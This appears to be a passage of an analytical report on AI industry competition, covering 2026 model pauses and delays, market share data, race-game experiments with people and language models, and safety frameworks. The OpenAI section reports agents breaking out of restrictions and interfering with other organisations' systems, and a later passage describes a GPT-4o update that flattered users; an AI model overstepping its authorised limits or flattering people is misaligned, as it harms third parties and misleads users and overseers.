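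The timing also suggests that the suspension was not the main reason for GLM's rise. In early June customers sent GLM models about 63 billion tokens a day. On the three days after the suspension they sent only 42, 36 and 50 billion, though two of those days fell on a weekend. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and reached 600 billion the next day, when it published the weights. If Fable's users had been looking for any available substitute, GLM's traffic should have started to rise on 13 June. A new model at a tenth of Fable's price might have attracted many customers even without the suspension.

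The figures are also rather rough. At 63 billion tokens a day, GLM would have had nearly 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in early June, rather than zero. The eight shares add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks, leaving almost nothing for Moonshot, Alibaba or xAI. And because GLM is cheap, its 6.7% share of the text represents much less than 6.7% of the revenue.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. The four most popular models there in the week of the suspension were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had less than 5% of the traffic despite ChatGPT's popularity. Large companies, which matter most to Anthropic, often buy from it directly or through a cloud provider. The research firm Forrester, cited in the blog post, thought Anthropic's direct losses were limited because companies had only three days to build Fable into their work.

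Evidence from smaller groups of customers can be misleading. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, published by Kilo, which sells a coding tool, reported that MiniMax's M3 had become the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter since news of the suspension broke. But MiniMax's share of all OpenRouter traffic fell by about four percentage points after the week of the suspension. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in *Quantitative Analysis*, described the change as "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers sent some of their work to GLM and used other models for the rest, as before.

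#### What rivals released

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 within a week of the suspension, but it must have trained the model earlier, so the suspension could have affected only the timing of the release. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* ranked it first among models with published weights, though it was still behind Fable. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, called GLM-5.2 "just a tick below" Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic's customers could still use.

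The obvious American alternative was GPT-5.5, which The Next Web noted cost half as much as Fable. OpenAI also had a stronger model, GPT-5.6, almost ready. It previewed the model to a limited group of partners on 26 June, according to MixRoute (2026), which resells access to AI models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, though Altman criticised the policy, and released the model more widely in July.

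On 12 July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three versions of GPT-5.6, was clearly in the same class as Fable and Mythos. Techzine had predicted that GPT-5.6 would not match Fable. Anthropic had just extended its subscribers' access to Fable for another week, which Willison attributed to competition from the new model.

OpenAI reached Fable's level about a month after Fable launched, when the suspension had already ended. During the 18 days that the government kept Fable off the market, nobody sold the general public a model as good. Bove concluded that the return of Fable and Mythos put the market back where it had been before the government's order.

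The one-month gap also leaves out the time Anthropic kept Mythos to itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Measured from February, OpenAI took about five months to release an equivalent. The real gap may have been shorter, since OpenAI could also have had GPT-5.6 for some time before releasing it. But the public release dates alone make Anthropic look easier to replace than it may have been.

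The government restrained both companies, so OpenAI could not take full advantage of Anthropic's absence. The order may also have slowed research at Anthropic, whose foreign employees lost access to its best models, but nobody has published evidence on that.

### July to October 2026: OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI agents it was training or testing broke out of their restrictions and interfered with other organisations' systems. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in training. Kahn (2026) reported this pause and new security controls in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also held its largest planned reinforcement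 learning run until 28 August.

In late September, OpenAI went further and paused most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited by NDTV. NDTV puts the number of models from the main American developers at ten to twelve. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

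| Month | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| August | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks; keeps its largest run on hold until the 28th | Anthropic has also been holding models back |
| September | Starts releasing GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd; pauses most work on its best models late in the month | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd; Chinese companies launch 16 models |
| October | Does not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Google releases the first Gemini 4 models |
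| November | GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI by the middle of the month | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 on the 9th; Google releases Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th |

The number of releases shows that rivals didn't stop, but it can't show whether OpenAI's pause made them speed up or slow down. It counts a small variant the same as a major new model, and NDTV gives no figure for an earlier month to compare it with. Most of the September models must also have been in training before OpenAI disclosed its first pause.

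In August, before the September releases, Siegler thought the whole frontier was "sort of paused", with both OpenAI and Anthropic holding models back. He took seriously the possibility that the companies feared what they were building, but he also listed less flattering explanations. They might have been short of computing power, wanted to cut spending before going public, or hoped that talk of danger would bring in rules that kept competitors out.

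The best models kept improving. The top ECI score rose from 167 in September to 174 in Globaia's later chart. Allowing a couple of points for refitting, that is a gain of about five points in roughly three months, compared with three or four at the usual rate. The frontier might have risen even faster if OpenAI had not paused.

OpenAI lost surprisingly little ground. Less than three weeks after announcing the first pause, it released its strongest public model yet, and by mid-November it was level with Anthropic on the ECI.

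There is also little sign that OpenAI's customers left because of the pauses. They could still use its existing models, so the pauses left no gap like the one after Fable's suspension. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly, but Kahn already had it on course for $65 billion in August, before the pauses could have had much effect.

OpenAI's decision is only modest evidence that a leader will sacrifice its position for safety. A model that ignores its instructions and attacks other companies would be a legal and commercial disaster, so a developer interested only in profit might have paused too. But OpenAI paused while rivals were releasing strong models, which is hard to explain if competition always forces developers to continue.

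### November 2026: Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the company wanted better security around the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will extend the delay if the work has not gone well enough by January.

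Unlike a delayed release, this delay slowed an early stage of research, while Anthropic was at or near the front. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, the company lost as much progress on those tasks as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay a year earlier.

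But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The article also reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. These moves may slow Anthropic more than the delay, especially if those people stay in their new jobs after January.

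Anthropic also held back some finished models. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* says the company postponed some launches and the full internal deployment of one advanced model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions both the pause on general releases and the recent updates to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic had released those two models on 9 November, so customers had little reason to leave.

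#### Can anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. The blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But the prospectus does not prove that the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

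A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would have set it back very little. Another commenter replies that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic might also be able to check the training dates, if the company lets them publish what they find.

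#### How rivals responded

No rival had announced a matching delay by early December. OpenAI published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay, but UA.News describes it as a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, not a decision to slow OpenAI's own training. Google released Gemini 4 Neon twelve days before the essay, so the release can't have been a reply to it, though Google could have read about the delay in the prospectus.

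It is too early to say whether a rival will overtake Anthropic in capability. The delayed model would not have been ready for months even without the delay, so any gap should appear in 2027. If Anthropic lost six weeks and a rival was two weeks behind, the rival would be about four weeks ahead, provided neither changed its speed. Anthropic might recover some of that time through smaller-scale research.

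Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which required some funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they did not punish Anthropic heavily for it.

A third commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, suggests that Anthropic may have felt able to slow down because it was in less danger of being overtaken. New defences against distillation were holding Chinese companies back, and OpenAI had just lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems. If he is right, Anthropic's restraint depended partly on OpenAI's, much as some of the economic models predict, and the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a fast rival right behind it.

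Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "accelerates the field", although he thinks a leader can also persuade others to adopt safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026) is more critical, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. Both views imply that rivals would feel less pressure if Anthropic slowed down for long enough. Neither writer measures the effect, and a six-week delay is probably too short to reveal it.

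### Scoring the five episodes

| Episode | Replacement in capability | Replacement in the market | Replacement in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: Google and Anthropic withhold chatbots | Unclear: OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 | Yes, within weeks | No at first: OpenAI was less cautious, and the others then followed it |
| Early 2026: Pentagon drops Anthropic | Not tested: Anthropic's research continued | Yes for the contract, within hours | Disputed: OpenAI accepted broader terms but claimed similar limits |
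| June 2026: Fable 5 suspended | Yes, but only after the suspension ended | Small and partly temporary | Not tested: the government restrained OpenAI too |
| July–October 2026: OpenAI pauses | Largely: rivals were close and kept improving | No clear sign: existing products stayed on sale | Mixed: rivals kept releasing, but Anthropic held some models back |
| November 2026: Anthropic delays pretraining | Too early to tell | No gap to fill | No matching delay by early December |

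Rivals quickly filled a gap in the market in 2022 and again when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. Both times OpenAI had something ready to offer, and the cautious company had nothing its would-be customers could use instead. When the government suspended Fable, Anthropic's customers still had Opus 4.8, and most of those on OpenRouter seem to have stayed. They would have had to go elsewhere if Anthropic had disappeared, so the June figures probably understate how much of the market rivals would take after a permanent exit.

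None of the episodes shows that capability progress would have been the same without the leader. OpenAI's pauses come closest, because the top score kept rising. But two weeks of progress adds only about half a point on the ECI, and six weeks about 1.6 points, while a single model's score can be uncertain by three points either way. The index could easily fail to show how a pause that short affected OpenAI or its rivals.

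Short pauses also end before rivals have had time to change their plans. A model released a few weeks into a pause was in development long before it. A six-week pause doesn't deprive rivals of the leader's new ideas for long, and it doesn't free the leader's staff and chips for them to take over. A permanent exit would do both. Losing the ideas could slow rivals down, while gaining the staff and chips could speed them up, and the short pauses of 2026 can't show which effect would be larger.

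When several companies hold back at once, it is also hard to tell why. In August 2026 Anthropic might have been cautious because OpenAI had slowed down, or because both had found similar faults in their models. In June the same government restrained both companies. A much better test would be for one leader to stop training for a year, in a way outsiders could verify, while its rivals were free to continue. Anthropic's delay could come closer to that if the company extends it well beyond January and lets its outside evaluators confirm the dates.

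## Does competition reduce safety work?

If pressure from rivals makes almost any company less careful, a new leader would probably take much the same risks as the old one. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether that happens. Experiments and studies of other fields can isolate the effect of pressure better, but their subjects were online volunteers, language models and biologists rather than AI companies. The AI companies' record is more relevant but harder to interpret, because much of it consists of anonymous accounts and policy documents.

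### A race game with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 340 people play a simple race online, in pairs. Each player ran a company, and in every round both players chose at the same time whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. An Unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

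Only the winner faced this risk, or both players if they tied. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had half that chance. The table shows what these rules imply for a race of average length, which was nine rounds. It also shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

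| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Expected points if both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Expected points for choosing Unsafe once against a rival who never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe choices in the experiment | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At the two higher levels of risk, a pair that always races does much worse than a pair that never races. But a single Unsafe choice against a Safe rival wins the whole prize, and even at the highest level it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The temptation to choose Unsafe is very strong at every level, which may be why people were no more careful at the 90% risk level than at the 60% level.

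Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would be. They had also predicted that players' general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction. Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which the researchers added later, but at that level two players who both race do slightly better than two who are both careful, so the players had little reason to be careful.

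The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after the opponent chose Safe would choose it about 70% of the time after the opponent chose Unsafe. If AI companies behave like this, a leader's restraint could spread to its rivals, as some of the economic models predict.

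This finding came from an exploratory analysis and may not mean that players were copying each other. Some pairs may have been more inclined to race from the start. When Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for lasting differences between pairs, the link weakened and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still, although the paper takes its title from this finding. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis ignored players' first moves (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

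The rules also give a losing player a reason to be reckless. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up can choose Unsafe in every round and collect the higher payoff without risk. In contrast, an AI company whose model helps someone build a weapon will face the consequences even if it is behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but gave every player a rival, so their experiment can't show that having a rival makes people less careful. That is the biggest obstacle to applying it to AI companies. The experiment does show that many people will accept a large risk to themselves for a prize that only the winner gets. Companies might accept even more risk, because much of the harm would fall on others, or less, because they have to consider regulators and their reputations.

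### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, and the human players 56%. Opus 5 responded to the danger far more sharply than people had, choosing Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

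Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of rounds when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last, as the falling-behind theory predicts. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the model chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). The researchers suspect this is because players who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so. The other model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

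Adding competitors also didn't steadily make the models choose Unsafe more often. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

The description of the executive had much larger effects. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. This appears to count against the structural argument, because players with identical incentives behaved very differently, and an instruction about character mattered more than position in the race.

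But it is doubtful that the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect errors rather than strategy. Even perfect play would reveal little about the company that made the model, so Gemini's high score is no reason to think Google reckless. The study is more useful as a warning against treating language-model simulations of the AI race as forecasts.

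### Racing to publish first

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the real work of structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a protein's structure gets most of the credit. The database records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the structure, and includes scores for how well the structure fits the experimental data. Economists can therefore measure both the speed and the quality of each project.

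Hill and Stein counted a project as part of a race if different teams were working on the same protein structure at about the same time. That was true of roughly 8% of the structures from ordinary university and industry laboratories. But scientists rush because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, and the database doesn't record whether they feared one. So Hill and Stein also used facts known before the work began to estimate each protein's potential, meaning how often other scientists would probably cite its structure. High-potential proteins were over 60% more likely than low-potential ones to be the subject of a race.

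Ordinary laboratories finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, but at a quality 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

Allowing for the size and complexity of important proteins, which might make them harder to solve well, reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had much less to gain from coming first. *Race to the bottom*, the two economists' policy brief for the Stanford research institute SIEPR, quotes one such group's aim to be "less influenced by personal, institutional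 or commercial gain".

If high-potential proteins were just harder, the quality of these groups' work on them should have fallen as much as the other laboratories' did. It fell much less, and these groups spent nearly two months longer on high-potential structures than on low-potential ones. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of laboratory to competition.

| Comparison | Time | Quality |
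|---|---|---|
| High-potential against low-potential proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Biologists told to imagine that a rival was very likely rather than very unlikely | 11 months rather than 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

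The last row comes from a survey of 309 structural biologists in which Hill and Stein randomly varied the scenario. When the scenario included a likely rival, the biologists planned to finish six months sooner but to drop surprisingly few checks. They may have been reluctant to admit they would skip checks, or may have expected to save time in other ways. Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in other sciences, bringing the total to more than 8,000 responses. In nearly every field, a likely rival made researchers plan to work faster and check less.

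Hill and Stein say their findings should apply in other fields where people agree on which projects are valuable, coming second carries a penalty, and quality depends on steady work rather than lucky breakthroughs. AI meets the first condition, since every frontier developer wants the most capable general model. How much a developer loses by coming second is disputed, because a lead is worth less when customers can switch easily. Quality does depend on steady work in much of safety testing, where people find more faults the longer they look.

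The danger is greater in AI because a developer has less to lose by skipping a safety check than a biologist has by rushing a protein structure. A poor structure damages the biologist's own work, and other biologists can see its quality score. Many AI safety failures, however, would harm people who never bought the product, and outsiders often can't tell how well a company has tested a model.

The consequences can also be harder to repair in AI. Hill and Stein found that, in the field they studied, later teams eventually made up for most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can patch a model, but they can't recall published weights or undo a catastrophe.

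Some journals have tried to reduce the rush to publish by promising to consider papers from teams that have just been beaten to publication. SIEPR quotes the editors of one of these journals, eLife, who knew of researchers publishing before they had done all the necessary controls. If the reward for coming first makes people careless, then narrowing the gap in reward between first and second should help without any limit on speed, but AI developers have no equivalent of a journal editor who can narrow it for them.

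### Testing time at OpenAI

The best-known accounts of rushed safety testing at an AI company concern OpenAI. It announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet its launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them.

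The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's event. According to the newspaper's sources, a later analysis found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's own standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated its persuasiveness as a medium risk, which was within the limit for release. Although the two assessments differ, the launch is the clearest reported case of a rival's schedule determining how long a developer tested a model.

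In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff and outside groups now had only days to assess new models, according to eight people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month, had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had had six months, and one of them said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper linked the shorter testing times to pressure to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI.

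OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and its head of safety systems said that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is partly convincing, because faster work isn't always careless. The structural-genomics groups took about a year less than other laboratories to determine their structures, and the quality was no worse. But automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of, so they are a poor replacement for the two months of testing it took to discover what GPT-4 could do.

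GPT-4 may also be an unfair standard. It improved greatly on earlier models, and OpenAI finished training it before ChatGPT started the rush to release chatbots. Developers now release smaller improvements more often. A company that released a model every two months and tested each for six months would always have three in testing. Shorter tests may therefore result from more frequent releases, which might in turn result from competition.

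Nobody seems to have published comparable testing times for the models of 2026. Developers describe their tests in the reports that accompany new models, but seldom say how many days testers had with the final version. The year's long delays, such as Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos's general release, suggest that testing time has not simply kept shrinking, but a model can go unreleased for months without thorough testing. A better record would show how long outside testers had, which planned tests the company skipped, and whether it moved the release date when a test went badly.

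### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, in which it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

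OpenAI's reasoning concerns marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. Suppose Birch's model will tell anyone who asks how to make a dangerous virus. If Alder blocks the same request, the person asking will go to Birch instead, so Alder's filter protects almost nobody and still annoys legitimate biologists.

This argument works reasonably well for misuse, where a determined person needs only one unprotected model, but badly for accidents and loss of control, where, as Grace argues, each extra system adds danger. It therefore justifies an exception for only some kinds of severe harm.

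The clause could also lower standards step by step. If several developers each promise only to be safer than the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them. But OpenAI cannot use the clause to lower its standards first, since a rival must already have released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In this respect the clause resembles a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han studied in a simplified model of their game. A player using it starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last move, so two such players never choose Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90%, this was the only one of the model's four strategies that was stable against the others. Promises that depend on rivals can keep a safe industry safe, but once one company lowers its standards, they let the others do the same.

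In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough in time. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge came from Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which already allowed exceptions. A version from October 2024 added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

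Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

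This is the strongest documentary evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company gave competition as its reason. As the structural argument predicts, a developer with a reputation for caution made a demanding promise and withdrew it before having to keep it, as far as outsiders know.

Anthropic's reasoning also relies on much of the structural argument. Pausing alone is useless only if rivals would quickly build the same thing and would not slow down themselves. Rivals that depend on the leader's work might well slow down, and in some of the economic models, other rivals do too. An insincere company could give the same explanation, because it would allow almost any developer without a long lead to continue.

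A weaker promise does not necessarily mean less safety work. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. The new policy apparently did not require this, since OpenAI was level with Anthropic on the ECI and Anthropic therefore had no significant lead. But outsiders could tell in advance from the old policy when Anthropic would have to pause, and they now depend much more on the judgment of whoever runs the company.

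### When competition raises standards

Competition has not prevented safety frameworks from spreading. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, drawing on ideas from the organisation that became METR. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had one. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of imitation, which it calls a "race to the top".

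Publishing a document takes little effort, so a company's adoption of a burdensome safeguard is better evidence of how competition affects safety work. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could not rule it out. Two months later OpenAI took the same precautionary approach to biological and chemical risks with its ChatGPT agent. Filters of this kind cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions. Both companies added them before they had to, which suggests that competition does not always push safeguards down to the lowest level on the market.

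Still, OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic. The two companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time, and OpenAI already had its own framework to follow. Governments also pushed developers to adopt frameworks, first at Seoul and later through laws such as California's, which has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. Exceptions to the rules also spread. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the measures in its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

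Customers could also reward careful companies. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED in December 2025 that businesses building their work around AI had little reason to choose a competitor whose model made more mistakes or produced more harmful content. She was promoting her own product, but the argument is sensible, if limited, because a bank does not want a model that invents figures and a software company does not want one that deletes its files.

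Customers mostly pay for protection against harm to themselves. Few banks will ask for help with a virus, so a filter that blocks such requests is worth little to them, and they may resent it when it blocks harmless requests. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filter in June 2026, its customers got a worse coding tool. Competition for business customers should therefore improve reliability much more than protection for the public.

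Ordinary users may even prefer a less safe model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after widespread complaints. It later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but it had gone ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. The complaints led to a quick fix only because the fault was easy to see, and users could not have noticed a model that was unusually good at hiding its intentions.

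The pauses of 2026 are better evidence that companies can resist pressure, but they don't show that competition has no effect. A company might pause for two weeks after a serious incident and still test less year-round than it would without rivals. Competition could also increase the amount of safety work but reduce it relative to the danger, if models' capabilities grow faster than safety teams do.

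### What do developers spend on safety?

A direct test would compare what companies spend on safety before and after a rival catches up, but no usable figures exist. OpenAI made the most specific public promise. In July 2023, it promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

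That case shows why a promised share is a poor measure of actual spending. The promised share applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so the same amount was a much smaller share of what the company had a year later. Companies could also disagree in good faith about what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one developer might put the whole cost under safety and another under product development. Staff numbers have the same problem. Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety and security in late 2026 show the direction of change at one company but not the share of its work that goes to safety.

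In Gan's economic model, companies devote 5% of their computing power to safety, an assumption that nobody outside the companies can check. To find out whether competition lowers the real share, researchers would need several developers to report this share under the same definitions for a few years, including years in which the leader changed.

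## Does competition speed up releases and capability?

A company that feels threatened can release a finished model sooner, or it can try to build the next one faster. These responses can conflict if the company takes researchers off long-term work to improve its current product. Outsiders can see release dates but know very little about when development started or finished.

### How often companies release better models

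Epoch AI publishes a list of models with their release dates and ECI scores, which runs to 13 August 2026. Developers release so many small and specialised versions that a simple count is not very informative, so the table below includes a model only if it scored higher than everything its developer had released before. It shows the median number of days between one such model and the next, grouped by the year the later model was released.

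| Developer | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 85 days | 61 days | 49 days |
| Anthropic | 118 days | 75 days | 56 days |
| Google | 143 days | 68 days | 134 days |

The typical wait fell by more than half at Anthropic and by about two-fifths at OpenAI. Google's halved and then went back up, although its last figure is based on only two waits. OpenAI's 2026 figure leaves out a long wait that had not ended by August. After GPT-5.5 Pro in April, it took OpenAI 133 days to release a clearly better model, GPT-6 Astra. (GPT-5.6 Sol came out in between but scored 0.6 points lower, which is well within the margin of error.)

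The steps between models also got smaller. Each new best model from these three companies added 4.4 points on average in 2024, 3.3 in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026. So some of the extra releases split the same progress into smaller steps.

Whole-number generations have sped up much less. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6. But Anthropic took about eight months to go from Claude 2 to Claude 3, then 15 to reach Claude 4 and almost 13 to reach Claude 5. Google has taken 11 or 12 months for each generation of Gemini. This is a rough check, because companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, but it suggests that most of the speed-up is in the versions released between generations. Competition is one possible reason. Another is that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which lets them improve an already pretrained model and release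 it whenever it is good enough.

Frequent releases can also hide what a company has already built. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in April and May 2026 while holding back the much stronger Mythos.

### OpenAI's response to DeepSeek R1

Two episodes are often given as proof that a rival's launch can change a release date. The first began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In a post on 28 January, OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive and promised, "We will pull up some releases." BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* quotes the post and points out that OpenAI had already unveiled its next big model, o3. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reports the end of the post, which got less attention, where Altman wrote that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap.

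OpenAI released o3-mini three days after the post, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would launch in about two weeks. The model was also smaller and cheaper, and scored slightly below o1.

OpenAI's next advance at the frontier, o3, arrived on 16 April, 120 days after o1. That was its longest gap between such advances from the spring of 2024 to the spring of 2026. In February Altman had planned to release o3 only as part of GPT-5, but in April he released it separately and said that GPT-5 would take a few more months. He gave technical reasons for the change, though pressure from rivals may have made it harder to leave o3 unreleased. Either way, R1 did not obviously lead OpenAI to release its most capable models sooner.

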